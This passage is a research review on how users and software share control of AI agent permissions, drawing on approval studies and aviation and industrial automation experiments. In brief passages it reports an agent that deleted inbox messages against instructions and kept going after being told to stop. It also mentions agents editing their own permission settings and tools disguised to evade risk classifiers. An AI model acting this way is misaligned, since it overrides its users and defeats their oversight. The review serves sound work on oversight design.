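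One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that went too far. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching requests approved when asked |
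|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent made a request, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even so, the three groups reported similar levels of control.

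It is unclear why writing rules made people more willing to approve. They may have assumed any request that reached them had already passed some check. People who chose "never" also saw fewer requests, which raises the approval rate among the remaining requests. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for this group after the initial randomisation.

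Not every approval in this experiment was a mistake. Yan classed any action the task did not call for as overreach. One example was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people who were asked about every action approved, perhaps because they were glad of the offer. For other actions, such as reading bank transactions or deleting an old work timesheet, about a third of that group said yes.

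The first group's 59.6% and the testers' 13.6% measure different things. Yan's participants only had to supervise, for about 11 minutes in total. The requests described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the actions should have been refused. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and met one bad command among many routine ones, which is closer to how developers use agents. The studies can't show which of these differences contributes most to the gap. Fewer requests did not seem to improve people's judgement, since the group that saw 10 blocked no more than the group that saw 18.

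Researchers have also built permission assistants, programs that help people answer an agent's requests or answer some on their behalf. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them. Input from the user improved privacy and security, but the results depended on realistic behaviour such as permission fatigue, and no design was best in every setting. According to Yan, one assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the tests showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. The requests were answered by simulated users, who were a poor guide in the smart speaker study described earlier, so the ranking of the designs may not hold for real people.

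Other assistants learn from a person's past answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes one that predicts a user's decisions about data access from the context and the user's earlier decisions. If someone approved the last fifty requests without reading them, the assistant will learn to approve the next one with high confidence. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

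### What asking is worth when people miss bad actions

Catch rates affect when an agent should ask. The earlier worked example assumed that the user always answered correctly. With an unwanted action worth −3, asking was best whenever the probability that the user wanted the action was between 0.29 and 0.95.

Suppose instead that the user approves every wanted action but stops only a share c of the unwanted ones. As before, each question lowers utility by 0.2. If the action is wanted, asking is still worth 0.8. If it is unwanted, asking is worth 0.6 when the user stops the action and −3.2 when they let it through. The expected utility of asking is therefore

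p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × [c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × (−3.2)]

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the term in square brackets is −2.68. Asking is then better than acting only if p is below 0.61, and better than doing nothing only if p is above 0.87. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice.

| Share of unwanted actions the user stops | Probabilities at which asking is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29–0.95 |
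| 90% | 0.54–0.94 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants, asked about everything) | 0.78–0.91 |
| 34% | only at 0.84 |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | none |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | none |

Asking becomes worthwhile only once the user stops about 34% of unwanted actions. If a careless approval takes the user no effort, so that a missed action is worth −3 instead of −3.2, the threshold falls to about 30%. Testers were well below both thresholds even early in their sessions, so cutting the number of prompts to keep everyone that fresh would not have made asking worthwhile.

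Higher stakes barely change this. If an unwanted action is worth −30, asking becomes worthwhile at a catch rate of 29%, and the threshold never falls below about 28.6%, however bad the action is. If the user is unlikely to notice a harmful mistake, for example because they approve prompts by reflex, asking gives little protection and it is better not to act.

The result depends much more on how annoying a question is. If each question lowers utility by 0.05 instead of 0.2, a catch rate of about 8.5% is enough, and at 13.6% asking is best between 0.84 and 0.90. People who click without reading may lose very little each time. But designers can't count on combining low annoyance with a higher catch rate, because the attention that would raise the catch rate also makes questions tiring.

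The calculation also assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate, that it can skip the action, and that the user is equally likely to miss any unwanted action. The last assumption is probably wrong, because Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked deletions more carefully. Users may therefore catch an unwanted `rm` command more often than an unwanted script with a harmless name.

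The same calculation can include an action classifier. If the classifier stops 89% of unwanted actions, blocks no wanted ones and never interrupts the user, then letting the agent act with it in place is better than doing nothing whenever p is above 0.37. But if the user answers perfectly, asking is still best when p is between 0.29 and 0.52, because the user stops the 11% of unwanted actions that the classifier misses. If an unwanted action is worth −30, asking that user is best up to 0.94. This agrees with Anthropic's advice, repeated in August, that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

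A user who rarely reads requests also weakens the hard limit on permission proposed by Tang and colleagues. A reflexive "yes" meets the formal requirement, and the permission ledger would record it as consent. But if the user would have approved 86 out of 100 dangerous commands, the record is very weak evidence of what they were willing to allow.

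## Experiments on whether the system or the user should change the level of automation

Most users of coding agents change permission modes themselves. This is called adaptable automation, and researchers in aviation, vehicle control and industry have compared it with adaptive automation, in which the system makes the change. A system can take over a task without using any of the person's attention, but it may do so when the person doesn't expect it. A person who makes the change isn't surprised by it, but has to notice that they need help while they are busy. Few experiments have tested both arrangements on the same task.

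### Brain signals against a button

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, describes two experiments for NASA with 40 students in each. The researchers analysed data from 36 students per experiment, because the other four could not do the tasks well enough. Each student did several flight-like tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on cross hairs, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. Only the joystick task, called tracking, could switch between manual and automatic.

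In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded the students' brain activity. Every two seconds, a computer calculated an "engagement index" from the last 20 seconds of the signal by dividing the strength of faster brain rhythms by that of slower ones. It compared the index with the student's own average during practice and switched the tracking task between automatic and manual control to keep engagement steady. Each member of a "yoked" control group received exactly the same switches as a partner in the first group, so their timing had nothing to do with the member's own brain activity.

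In the second experiment, students could press the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. These students also had yoked controls, who received their partners' switches but could not make any.

| Who controlled the switches | Workload (out of 100) | Tracking error | Fuel-level error | Gauge readings recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
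| The student's brain signals | 58.6 | 29.8 | 159.8 | 68.1% |
| Another student's brain signals | 63.3 | 28.1 | 146.3 | 60.7% |
| The student, with a button | 73.5 | 33.6 | 182.8 | 64.4% |
| Another student, with a button | 60.5 | 27.2 | 127.7 | 71.1% |

Bailey and colleagues found that workload was about 20% lower when brain signals controlled the switches than when users did so by button, and this was the only statistically significant difference between the two groups. The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), also reports better awareness of the gauges under adaptive control. In the NASA manuscript, however, the two groups' recall of the readings, 68% and 64%, did not differ significantly, so the awareness finding is less secure than the workload finding.

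Students with a button rated their workload 13 points higher and controlled the fuel tanks less well than yoked students, who received the same changes in automation without choosing them. All three groups without a choice reported similar workloads. Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to automate was an extra task, because students had to monitor their own performance as well as everything else.

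Students whose own brain signals controlled the switches did not do significantly better on any task than students who received switches based on a partner's signals, with one exception. Students whose questionnaire answers showed trust in automation recalled gauge readings about as well as other students when their own signals controlled the switches, but worse when a partner's did. The experiments therefore support relieving people of the decision to switch more than they support using brain signals to make it.

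Most students used the button to put tracking on automatic for only about 7% of the time, although a few reached 40%. Those who pressed it more often tracked less accurately and reported higher workload. Bailey and colleagues think pressing the button distracted them, but students who were struggling also had more reason to press it.

The ten-second limit may have made user control look less effective than it could be, since each button press gave very little relief. Bailey and colleagues suggest that longer periods, or letting the user choose the length, might work better. The brain-signal and button groups also came from separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two systems.

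### Supervising several unmanned aircraft

Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman (2012) used a simulation in which one person supervised several unmanned aircraft and had to assign tasks, check routes, analyse images and notice changes on the display. The level of automation changed only for the image analysis. In some trials the system set the level according to the participant's performance. In others, participants could change it at any time in a window on the screen. Each participant worked under both arrangements, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe the design and some of the results in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, but do not give the number of participants.

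Participants were slightly better at detecting changes when they controlled the level of automation, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Kidwell and colleagues also found that user control raised workload and made participants more confident in their decisions. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level keeps operators involved and so more alert to unexpected events, while managing it takes time from the task. The automation varied on a different task from change detection, so the improvement in change detection is some evidence that participants paid better attention to the whole display.

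Highly extraverted participants mostly chose the highest level of automation available, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed its recommendation (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). Less extraverted participants chose a medium level, at which the computer needed their consent (level 5). The correlation between extraversion and chosen level was very strong, but in an earlier experiment with 12 people, Ruff and Calhoun's group had found that links between personality and performance varied from task to task.

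The effects of system control depend on how designers set the trigger for changing the level of automation. In the group's first test of a trigger based on participants' performance, the system raised the level more often than it lowered it. People perform better with more automation, so once the level was high, their results rarely fell into the range that would have lowered it. The trigger therefore tended to keep people at high levels, where they are more likely to become complacent. The group then made it easier for the system to lower the level than to raise it. This kept participants at lower levels, and they still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

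### Process control with noise

In a much longer experiment in 2012, funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, 36 participants trained for three hours on a simulated, highly automated industrial process and then worked on it for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. For some participants, the level of automation changed in response to particular events, and for others it changed in response to their own performance. The rest changed it themselves.

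None of the three methods of control gave clearly better performance. Participants who controlled the level themselves managed the process more actively and reported more self-confidence than those under either kind of system control. Participants under the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. The researchers concluded that user control had marginal advantages and noted that it may also be easier to design.

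User control did not raise workload here, although it had for Bailey's students. The Swiss participants had far more training than the students, who practised for 20 minutes, and they did not have to renew their choice every ten seconds. Adaptive systems also differed in their effects on people, since performance-triggered changes brought extra fatigue and anxiety and event-triggered changes did not. Changes that follow poor performance may feel like criticism, or arrive when the person is already struggling, but the experiment did not test this.

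### Assembling gearboxes with a robot

In the most recent direct comparison, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (Berretta et al., 2025), 27 people assembled a simplified gearbox four times with a robot arm at a real workstation. The robot held the gears while the person inserted shafts and bearings, and the robot then placed the parts in the housing.

The experiment varied who controlled the robot's speed. For six people, a camera tracked their head and hands five times a second. The robot ran at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as they came closer, and stopped at 25 centimetres. Another 11 people could press buttons to choose 30%, 65% or 100% of the maximum speed, starting from 65%. For the remaining ten, the speed stayed at 65%.

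| Measure (average over four assemblies) | System sets speed | User sets speed | Fixed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cycle time, seconds | 320 | 381 | 446 |
| Flow | 8.5 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Task demands | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The robot finished its cycle significantly faster, by 16%, when the system set the speed than when the user did. Flow, the feeling of being absorbed in an activity and in control of it, was significantly higher under system control than at a fixed speed, but not significantly higher than under user control. People who set the speed themselves reported significantly higher demands and more autonomy than the fixed-speed group, but Berretta and colleagues found no significant difference from the system-controlled group on either measure. The gap in demands between the user-controlled and fixed-speed groups shrank with practice, from average ratings of 3.1 and 2.0 in the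 first assembly to 1.7 and 1.4 in the fourth.

Even the difference in speed needs careful interpretation, because speed was what the experiment manipulated. The measured time ran from the robot's first movement to its last, so it included stops caused by badly placed parts. Users changed the speed only about once on average, mostly to raise it to the maximum, so starting them at 100% might have removed part of the gap. But leaving a default alone for a while is a normal part of user control, so the delay is not purely an artefact.

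Berretta and colleagues recruited 31 people and excluded four who had failed a check on whether they understood how the robot's speed changed. Such misunderstanding is a real risk of adaptive automation, so excluding these people may have made it look better than it is. The automatic changes may also have made people uneasy, as ratings of safety and comfort were lowest in the system-controlled group, though not significantly so.

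### Comparisons collected in a review

Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 experimental studies, some of which compared system control of the automation level with user control. In a 2013 study by Sauer and colleagues, performance was better when the system controlled the level, but people who controlled it themselves had lower workload, better situation awareness and more trust in the system. Park and colleagues (2018) found that performance was better and workload was lower under system control, with workload measured both by questionnaires and objectively. Chen and colleagues (2017) did not find that either arrangement could maximise performance while maintaining situation awareness.

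Sauer's and Park's results on workload conflict. Saghafian and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement, because Sauer's group relied on self-reports while Park's also used objective measures. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bailey's students also rated their own workload and favoured system control. The review covers different industries and tasks, and Saghafian and colleagues warn against applying its general patterns to a particular setting.

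### User control when the automation fails

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) at Idaho National Laboratory tested the common claim that adaptable automation, in which the user changes the level, combines most of the benefits of full automation with the alertness of manual work. Their experiment, reported in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, shows what happens to user-controlled automation when something breaks. It did not include an adaptive system, which changes the level itself, so it cannot settle whether the system or the user should make the change.

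Sixteen employees ran a simulated chemical plant that supplied two customers. They had to keep seven values, such as tank levels, a temperature and concentrations, within limits. Everyone first had to run the plant manually for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. Over four more sessions, they then worked at each of four levels:

- manual control
- an intermediate level, at which the computer suggested a correction and carried it out if the operator confirmed
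- adaptable automation, in which the operator could hand over any of four stages of the process, provided that the earlier stages were also automatic
- full automation, which the operator could override

Customers sometimes changed their orders, and sometimes a pump lost flow or the automation failed, so that the operator had to step in.

| Level | Seconds out of range in the minute before a changed order | While changing over | In the minute after | After a fault |
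|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Adaptable automation was close to full automation in normal running, but operators using it handled faults worse than at the intermediate level. Over the three minutes around a changed order, they had 7.2 fewer seconds out of range than at the intermediate level, but 4.9 more after a fault. By this measure, adaptable automation is better unless faults are about one and a half times as common as changed orders, which would be unusual in a working plant. But the measure counts every second out of range equally, and the worst outcomes followed faults. In the minute after a fault, operators averaged 0.11 safety shutdowns with adaptable automation and 0.06 at the intermediate level.

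Le Blanc and colleagues had also expected adaptable automation to give better situation awareness than the intermediate level. When they paused the simulation and asked operators what had happened in the last three minutes, the average score was 5.74 out of 6 at both levels. Scores at all four levels were so close to the maximum that the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Operators reported lower workload with adaptable automation than at the intermediate or manual level, and described the process as more stable and less complex than at any other level, including full automation. Their opinion of adaptable automation was therefore more favorable than their handling of faults would justify.

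An earlier Idaho experiment with 101 students found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate levels, but participants had only an hour with the simulation. The second experiment gave people about ten hours and still did not confirm the claim. One possible explanation is that operators who hand over most of the process watch it much as they would under full automation, regardless of who chose the level of automation.

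### Results by outcome

The table includes only comparisons of system control with user control, so it leaves out the Idaho experiments. Sauer's, Park's and Chen's results come from summaries by Saghafian and colleagues.

| Outcome | Better under system control | Better under user control | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Berretta and colleagues (robot's speed); Kidwell and colleagues (image analysis, slightly); Sauer and colleagues; Park and colleagues | Kidwell and colleagues (change detection, slightly) | Bailey and colleagues; Swiss experiment |
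| Workload or demands | Bailey and colleagues; Kidwell and colleagues; Park and colleagues | Sauer and colleagues; Swiss experiment, against the performance trigger | Berretta and colleagues; Swiss experiment, against the event trigger |
| Situation awareness | Bailey and colleagues, journal version | Sauer and colleagues | Bailey and colleagues, NASA manuscript |
| Confidence, trust or felt autonomy | None | Kidwell and colleagues; Swiss experiment; Sauer and colleagues | Berretta and colleagues |
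| Fatigue and anxiety | None | Swiss experiment, against the performance trigger | Swiss experiment, against the event trigger |
| Flow | None | None | Berretta and colleagues |

The results agree most on how people feel about control. In three of the four studies that measured confidence, trust or autonomy, people scored higher when they set the level of automation themselves, and no study found the reverse. Where researchers found a difference in performance on the task whose automation changed, system control did slightly better. The results disagree most on workload. System control usually lowered it, but the effect depended on what triggered the change in automation, and probably also on how often users had to make a choice.

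Most of the groups had fewer than 20 people. The number of switches also often differed between groups, which can hide or mimic an effect of who controls the switching. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) had this problem when they compared two kinds of trigger in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, and they recommended yoked groups like Bailey's.

### Calhoun's case for user control

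In 2012, Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and her co-authors on the unmanned-aircraft experiment thought a system that rebalanced workload automatically might be better. Ten years later, in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, she argued that people should have the authority to change the level of automation. Berretta and colleagues summarise her reasons.

As systems become more autonomous, Calhoun worries about whether people can see what the system is doing, trust it and remain accountable for the result. Automatic changes that people can't predict, or that seem unreasonable, may irritate them, make them reject the system or leave them unsure what it is doing. She notes that studies of adaptive automation outnumber studies of adaptable automation by about ten to one. She therefore wants researchers to stop looking for the ideal adaptive system and to test user control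 with interfaces that make it quick and easy.

The experiments on unmanned aircraft give some support to the worry that people lose track of the level of automation. Ruff and Calhoun's group found that people finished two linked tasks, assigning aircraft and re-routing them, faster when both had a similar level of automation than when one was high and the other low. They concluded that frequent, fine adjustments could leave operators unsure which level applied to which task, and so cancel the benefit of automating. People are less likely to lose track of a level they have just chosen, though they can forget their own settings, and the experiment did not compare levels chosen by the user with levels set by the system.

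Her point about interfaces matters because the main drawback of user control in Bailey's and Kidwell's experiments was the effort it took. Ruff and Calhoun describe a control station that offers several levels of automation, from flying an aircraft by hand to speaking one command that starts planning for a series of automated tasks. Nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft thought it was promising. At one intermediate level, the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map, and the aircraft follows it. Most people could draw a complicated path in under a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this took about 90% less attention than flying the same path by hand.

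These results show that delegation can be quick, but not that it beats a system that delegates by itself, since neither test included one. Giving users a choice also doesn't guarantee better results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much the automation revealed about its reasoning, and these operators used the automation no more accurately than those with a fixed setting. None of the experiments measured accountability, and findings about workload could not show that someone was wrong to accept lower performance for the sake of clear responsibility.

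### The case for system control

Supporters of adaptive automation argue that a busy operator may not notice that they need more automation until it is too late, or may be too occupied to choose a level. Saghafian and colleagues report this risk from the studies they reviewed, along with a tendency for operators to use automation sparingly and change its level as little as possible. Bailey's students showed this tendency, mostly leaving tracking on manual despite a high workload.

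There is further evidence that adaptive automation works better than a fixed level of automation. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had people supervise an aircraft and a ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for changes. In one condition, software always identified targets for them. In another, it did so only if they were missing too many changes on the map. Both kinds of help improved on manual work, but people noticed more changes and reported lower workload when the help came only as needed.

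Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably lowered workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. Trust developed better when the person's state or an outside event triggered the change in automation, and when people could see the change and quickly override it. Changes triggered by performance carried more risk if they were opaque or badly timed, which is consistent with the fatigue and anxiety in the Swiss experiment.

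These studies compared system-made changes with manual or fixed automation, so they don't show that the system should make the change rather than the user. The timing of the system's changes may also matter little. Ruff and colleagues gave 24 people automation that changed either according to their performance or as time passed, and the two groups performed about equally well. In Bailey's experiment, students whose automation switched according to someone else's brain activity did nearly as well as those whose automation followed their own. If timing matters little, much of the benefit of adaptive automation may come from sparing people the decision, and a simple schedule that they know in advance might work almost as well. However, both experiments were small and could have missed a modest benefit from better timing.

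According to the review, Sauer and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the user controls the level of automation, but the system prompts them when their performance or physiological signals suggest that more automatic support would help. This might get hesitant operators to use automation, and they would still know about every change because they would make it themselves. However, the prompts would also interrupt people who are already overloaded, and none of the Bailey, Kidwell, Swiss or Berretta experiments included such prompts.

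## Which automation findings carry over to agent permission and autonomy settings

In the laboratory experiments, people steered a circle, supervised aircraft or ran a simulated plant, whereas agent users mostly hand over a job and answer questions about it. Before applying the laboratory findings, designers need to know which agent settings correspond to adaptable automation and which to adaptive automation.

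### How agent settings correspond to the two kinds of automation

A user who picks a permission mode or saves an allow rule is using adaptable automation, because the setting stays in place until the user changes it. Approving every action is one fixed level of automation, and the user controls the level only by being able to switch to another.

An action classifier resembles adaptive automation, since software determines whether each action goes ahead. But most of the laboratory systems responded to the operator's brain signals or performance, whereas a classifier responds to the proposed action, whether or not the user is alert. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) allows for both kinds of trigger, since a system in its framework can respond to its own state, its surroundings, the task or the user. One of its examples is a collision-avoidance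 system that takes control when another aircraft is about to hit. Like a classifier, this system responds to danger regardless of how well the pilot is coping.

The laboratory systems usually gave the machine more to do when the person struggled, whereas a classifier restricts the machine when an action looks risky. Blocking an action doesn't necessarily pass the decision to the person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent usually tries something else, and approval requests return only after repeated blocks. Bringing those requests back is adaptive automation in the strict sense, because software lowers the level of automation.

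Many products are hybrids in which the user sets limits, such as a working folder, a deny rule or a list of trusted websites, and the system decides within them. Employers and vendors can also set the level of autonomy. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 paper on workplace AI, notes that the person using a system is not always the one who chose its autonomy. The laboratory experiments did not include anything like a company changing the default for everyone.

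| Agent design | Who changes what the agent may do | What prompts the change | Closest laboratory arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode or allow rule | The user | The user's own judgement | Adaptable automation |
| Classifier that reviews each action | Software | The apparent risk of the action | Adaptive automation with an event trigger |
| Return to approval requests after repeated blocks | Software | The agent's recent record | Adaptive automation with a performance trigger, applied to the machine |
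| Classifier within limits that the user sets | The user and software | The user's judgement for the limits, and risk within them | A hybrid |
| Default chosen by a vendor or employer | A third party | Company policy | None |

### Proposed levels of autonomy for agents

Several researchers have proposed successors to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. The last column below lists roughly equivalent settings.

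| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Similar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on command while the user directs the work | Code suggestions in an editor |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the user | A plan that both can edit |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks about preferences | Clarification questions only |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only in risky cases specified in advance | An ask rule for deletions |
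| 5 | Observer | Acts alone while the user monitors | Bypass mode |

Claude Code's auto mode fits none of these well, because a second model does most of the approving, which the scale doesn't account for.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with one based on the agent's role and another based on how many tasks it can do without help. *OS-MAP* (2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to sort 416 computer tasks. A single number doesn't show how much damage an agent can do, so *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates autonomy, how far the agent works without the user, from agency, which depends on the tools it can reach. An unsupervised agent with few tools has high autonomy but low agency. Permission modes mainly change autonomy, and sandboxes mainly change agency.

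Most of these scales don't specify who moves an agent between levels. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is an exception. An agent at its level 3 can decide when to hand control back, so that level is adaptive by definition.

How designers implement an autonomy level also matters. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a supply-chain experiment in which each level is written into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it that the user is an approver. The model must then work out when to ask. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents run scientific workflows, has three levels called assist, approve and autopilot. It enforces approval through the agents' built-in permission mechanisms. At the default level, approve, agents can edit files in the user's project without asking but need consent to write anywhere else in the home folder. One reason is that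 an agent could otherwise edit its own permission settings and override the level the user chose.

### Where agents differ from laboratory automation

Laboratory operators watched a process as it ran, and laboratory measures of situation awareness cover what the operator knows about the present. Agent users often review the work later and may have to reconstruct what happened from a log. Even if they stay to watch, a stop button helps only if they notice the mistake in time. Six of the eight people in the first study by Zhou and colleagues said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over the agent's screen. The agent may also fail to stop when told. Yan cites the case of a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop.

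In the Idaho experiment, the researchers staged the faults that operators had to handle. An agent makes its own mistakes, and a mistake can also affect its judgement about whether to ask. If the agent also set its own autonomy level, it might give itself the most freedom when it was confidently wrong.

Unlike the laboratory systems, which nobody tried to deceive, an agent reads emails and web pages written by strangers, who can try to forge any signal that would give it more freedom. Yan warns that a malicious tool could use a harmless name to get past a model that sorts tools by risk. If the harness enforces the user's settings, a forged signal can't change them, but an attacker can still mislead the user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on manipulative web designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when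 they supervised an agent. But supervision narrowed their attention, made them less aware of the manipulation, added mental effort and weakened their sense of control.

A trigger that lowers an agent's autonomy only after performance drops would act too late for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. When an operator corrects a tank level late, the level is only out of range for some extra seconds. Average performance can also be misleading. A design that saves one minute on each of 1,000 tasks saves about 17 hours, which may not make up for sending one confidential file to a competitor.

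An agent can explain why it is asking, what it intends to do and what it is unsure of. This might remove some of the surprise that makes people dislike changes made by a system. But several people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they skipped the reasoning an agent displayed, or gave up on it because there was too much. The explanation also comes from the system that the user is supposed to check. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills, and found that plausible plans could lead people to trust an agent that was wrong.

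### Does system control lower workload?

Letting the system choose the automation level lowered workload in most of the laboratory comparisons, probably because it spared busy people a decision. Bailey's students had to renew their choice every ten seconds. Choosing a level takes an agent's user little effort, because they may do it only once a session and usually have no flying task at the same time. Most of the user's work is answering requests and following what the agent does. Software can reduce that work by handling requests itself, but the user can also reduce it by switching to a looser mode.

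Yan's timings suggest that the number of requests is also a poor measure of workload. People who approved every action averaged 142 seconds on 18 requests, while those who saw only the requests a model passed on averaged 120 seconds on 10. The model cut requests by 44% but time by only about 16%, because people spent 12 seconds on each remaining request instead of 8. People who wrote their own rules averaged 129 seconds, including the time to write them, which was not reliably less than the time for people who approved every action. Their effort ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group.

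He et al. found that taking part in an agent's planning and execution put a high mental load on users. This supports asking users to make fewer decisions, but the study did not test whether the system or the user should choose which ones to leave out.

The laboratory finding may apply more directly when the user is doing the work and the AI only helps. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people did web-based tasks with help from a language model. The system timed its help by using physiological and behavioural signals to predict when each person was struggling. Adaptive timing reduced workload and improved accuracy, and people accepted the help more often. This is similar to Bailey's use of brain signals, but the system adjusted the timing of its help and never acted on the user's behalf.

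The workload finding therefore carries over partly. Handling some requests without the user saves effort, but no agent study shows that it saves more when the system chooses those requests than when the user does.

### Does user control keep people active and confident?

In laboratory studies, people tended to report more confidence, trust or autonomy when they set the automation level themselves, probably because they knew which level applied. An agent's user can also know which level applies if they choose the mode and the harness enforces it.

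Some evidence from newer AI systems is consistent with this. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooperative game with AI partners and mostly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could adjust. They also judged it more predictable and effective. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, but could resist delegation started by the system.

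However, having more decisions to make does not always increase the sense of control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 450 people to versions of an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had given the agent real personal information, including things they did not want the others to know. One version asked for approval of every message, one asked only if a separate model detected something sensitive, and one sent everything without asking.

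People whose agent asked only about sensitive messages rated their sense of control 0.48 points higher than those who approved every message (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They also reported more trust and less concern about privacy. Letting the agent act without any approval had no significant effect on these ratings compared with always asking. The warnings about sensitive content looked the same in every version, so the difference seems to come from when people had to respond. But each agent sent only about five messages, too few to show how people feel after fifty approvals.

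Limits set in advance also helped. Participants whose agent could not access information they had marked as private were less concerned about privacy and more willing to use the agent than those whose agent could see everything. Because they had marked the information at the start, they did not have to check each message for it.

The rule-writers in Yan's experiment showed that feeling in control doesn't guarantee protection. He et al. found that involvement in the agent's work helped people repair bad plans but lowered their confidence in their decisions.

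How actively people oversee an agent seems to depend on what it asks them to judge. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A permission prompt usually concerns one technical step after the agent has chosen its approach. A plan comes earlier and lets the user supply something the agent lacks, such as a preference or a constraint. To review a plan, the user needs to know what they want, but not necessarily what each command does.

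In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a spreadsheet agent, with 24 people using both. In one version, the agent started work immediately. In the other, the user could turn on a plan mode, in which the agent asked clarifying questions and proposed up to seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit the steps and run only some of them, and the agent could not change the spreadsheet until the user told it to run the plan.

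With plan mode, people answered more questions at the start and made fewer corrections later. They also preferred it on measures of creativity and collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets were not notably different. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel. In a study by He and colleagues, involving users in planning made some plans worse.

The part of this finding about confidence carries over, though it gives little guidance about safety, and the part about activity carries over only partly. People engage more with plans than with single commands, but nobody has shown that this is because they control the level of autonomy.

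### Does either kind of control give better performance?

The laboratory experiments showed no consistent winner, perhaps because a system can respond faster while a person may have information the system lacks. Both advantages are probably larger with agents. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but a classifier can't detect that a spreadsheet holds the only copy of someone's accounts unless the user mentions it or a file it can read shows it.

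But that comparison was between reviewers and didn't settle who should choose when a reviewer steps in. He and colleagues summarise earlier research in which teams benefited more consistently when the AI chose which cases to hand to people than when people chose which to hand to the AI. This favours system control but doesn't show how well the result holds for agents that can delete files or send messages.

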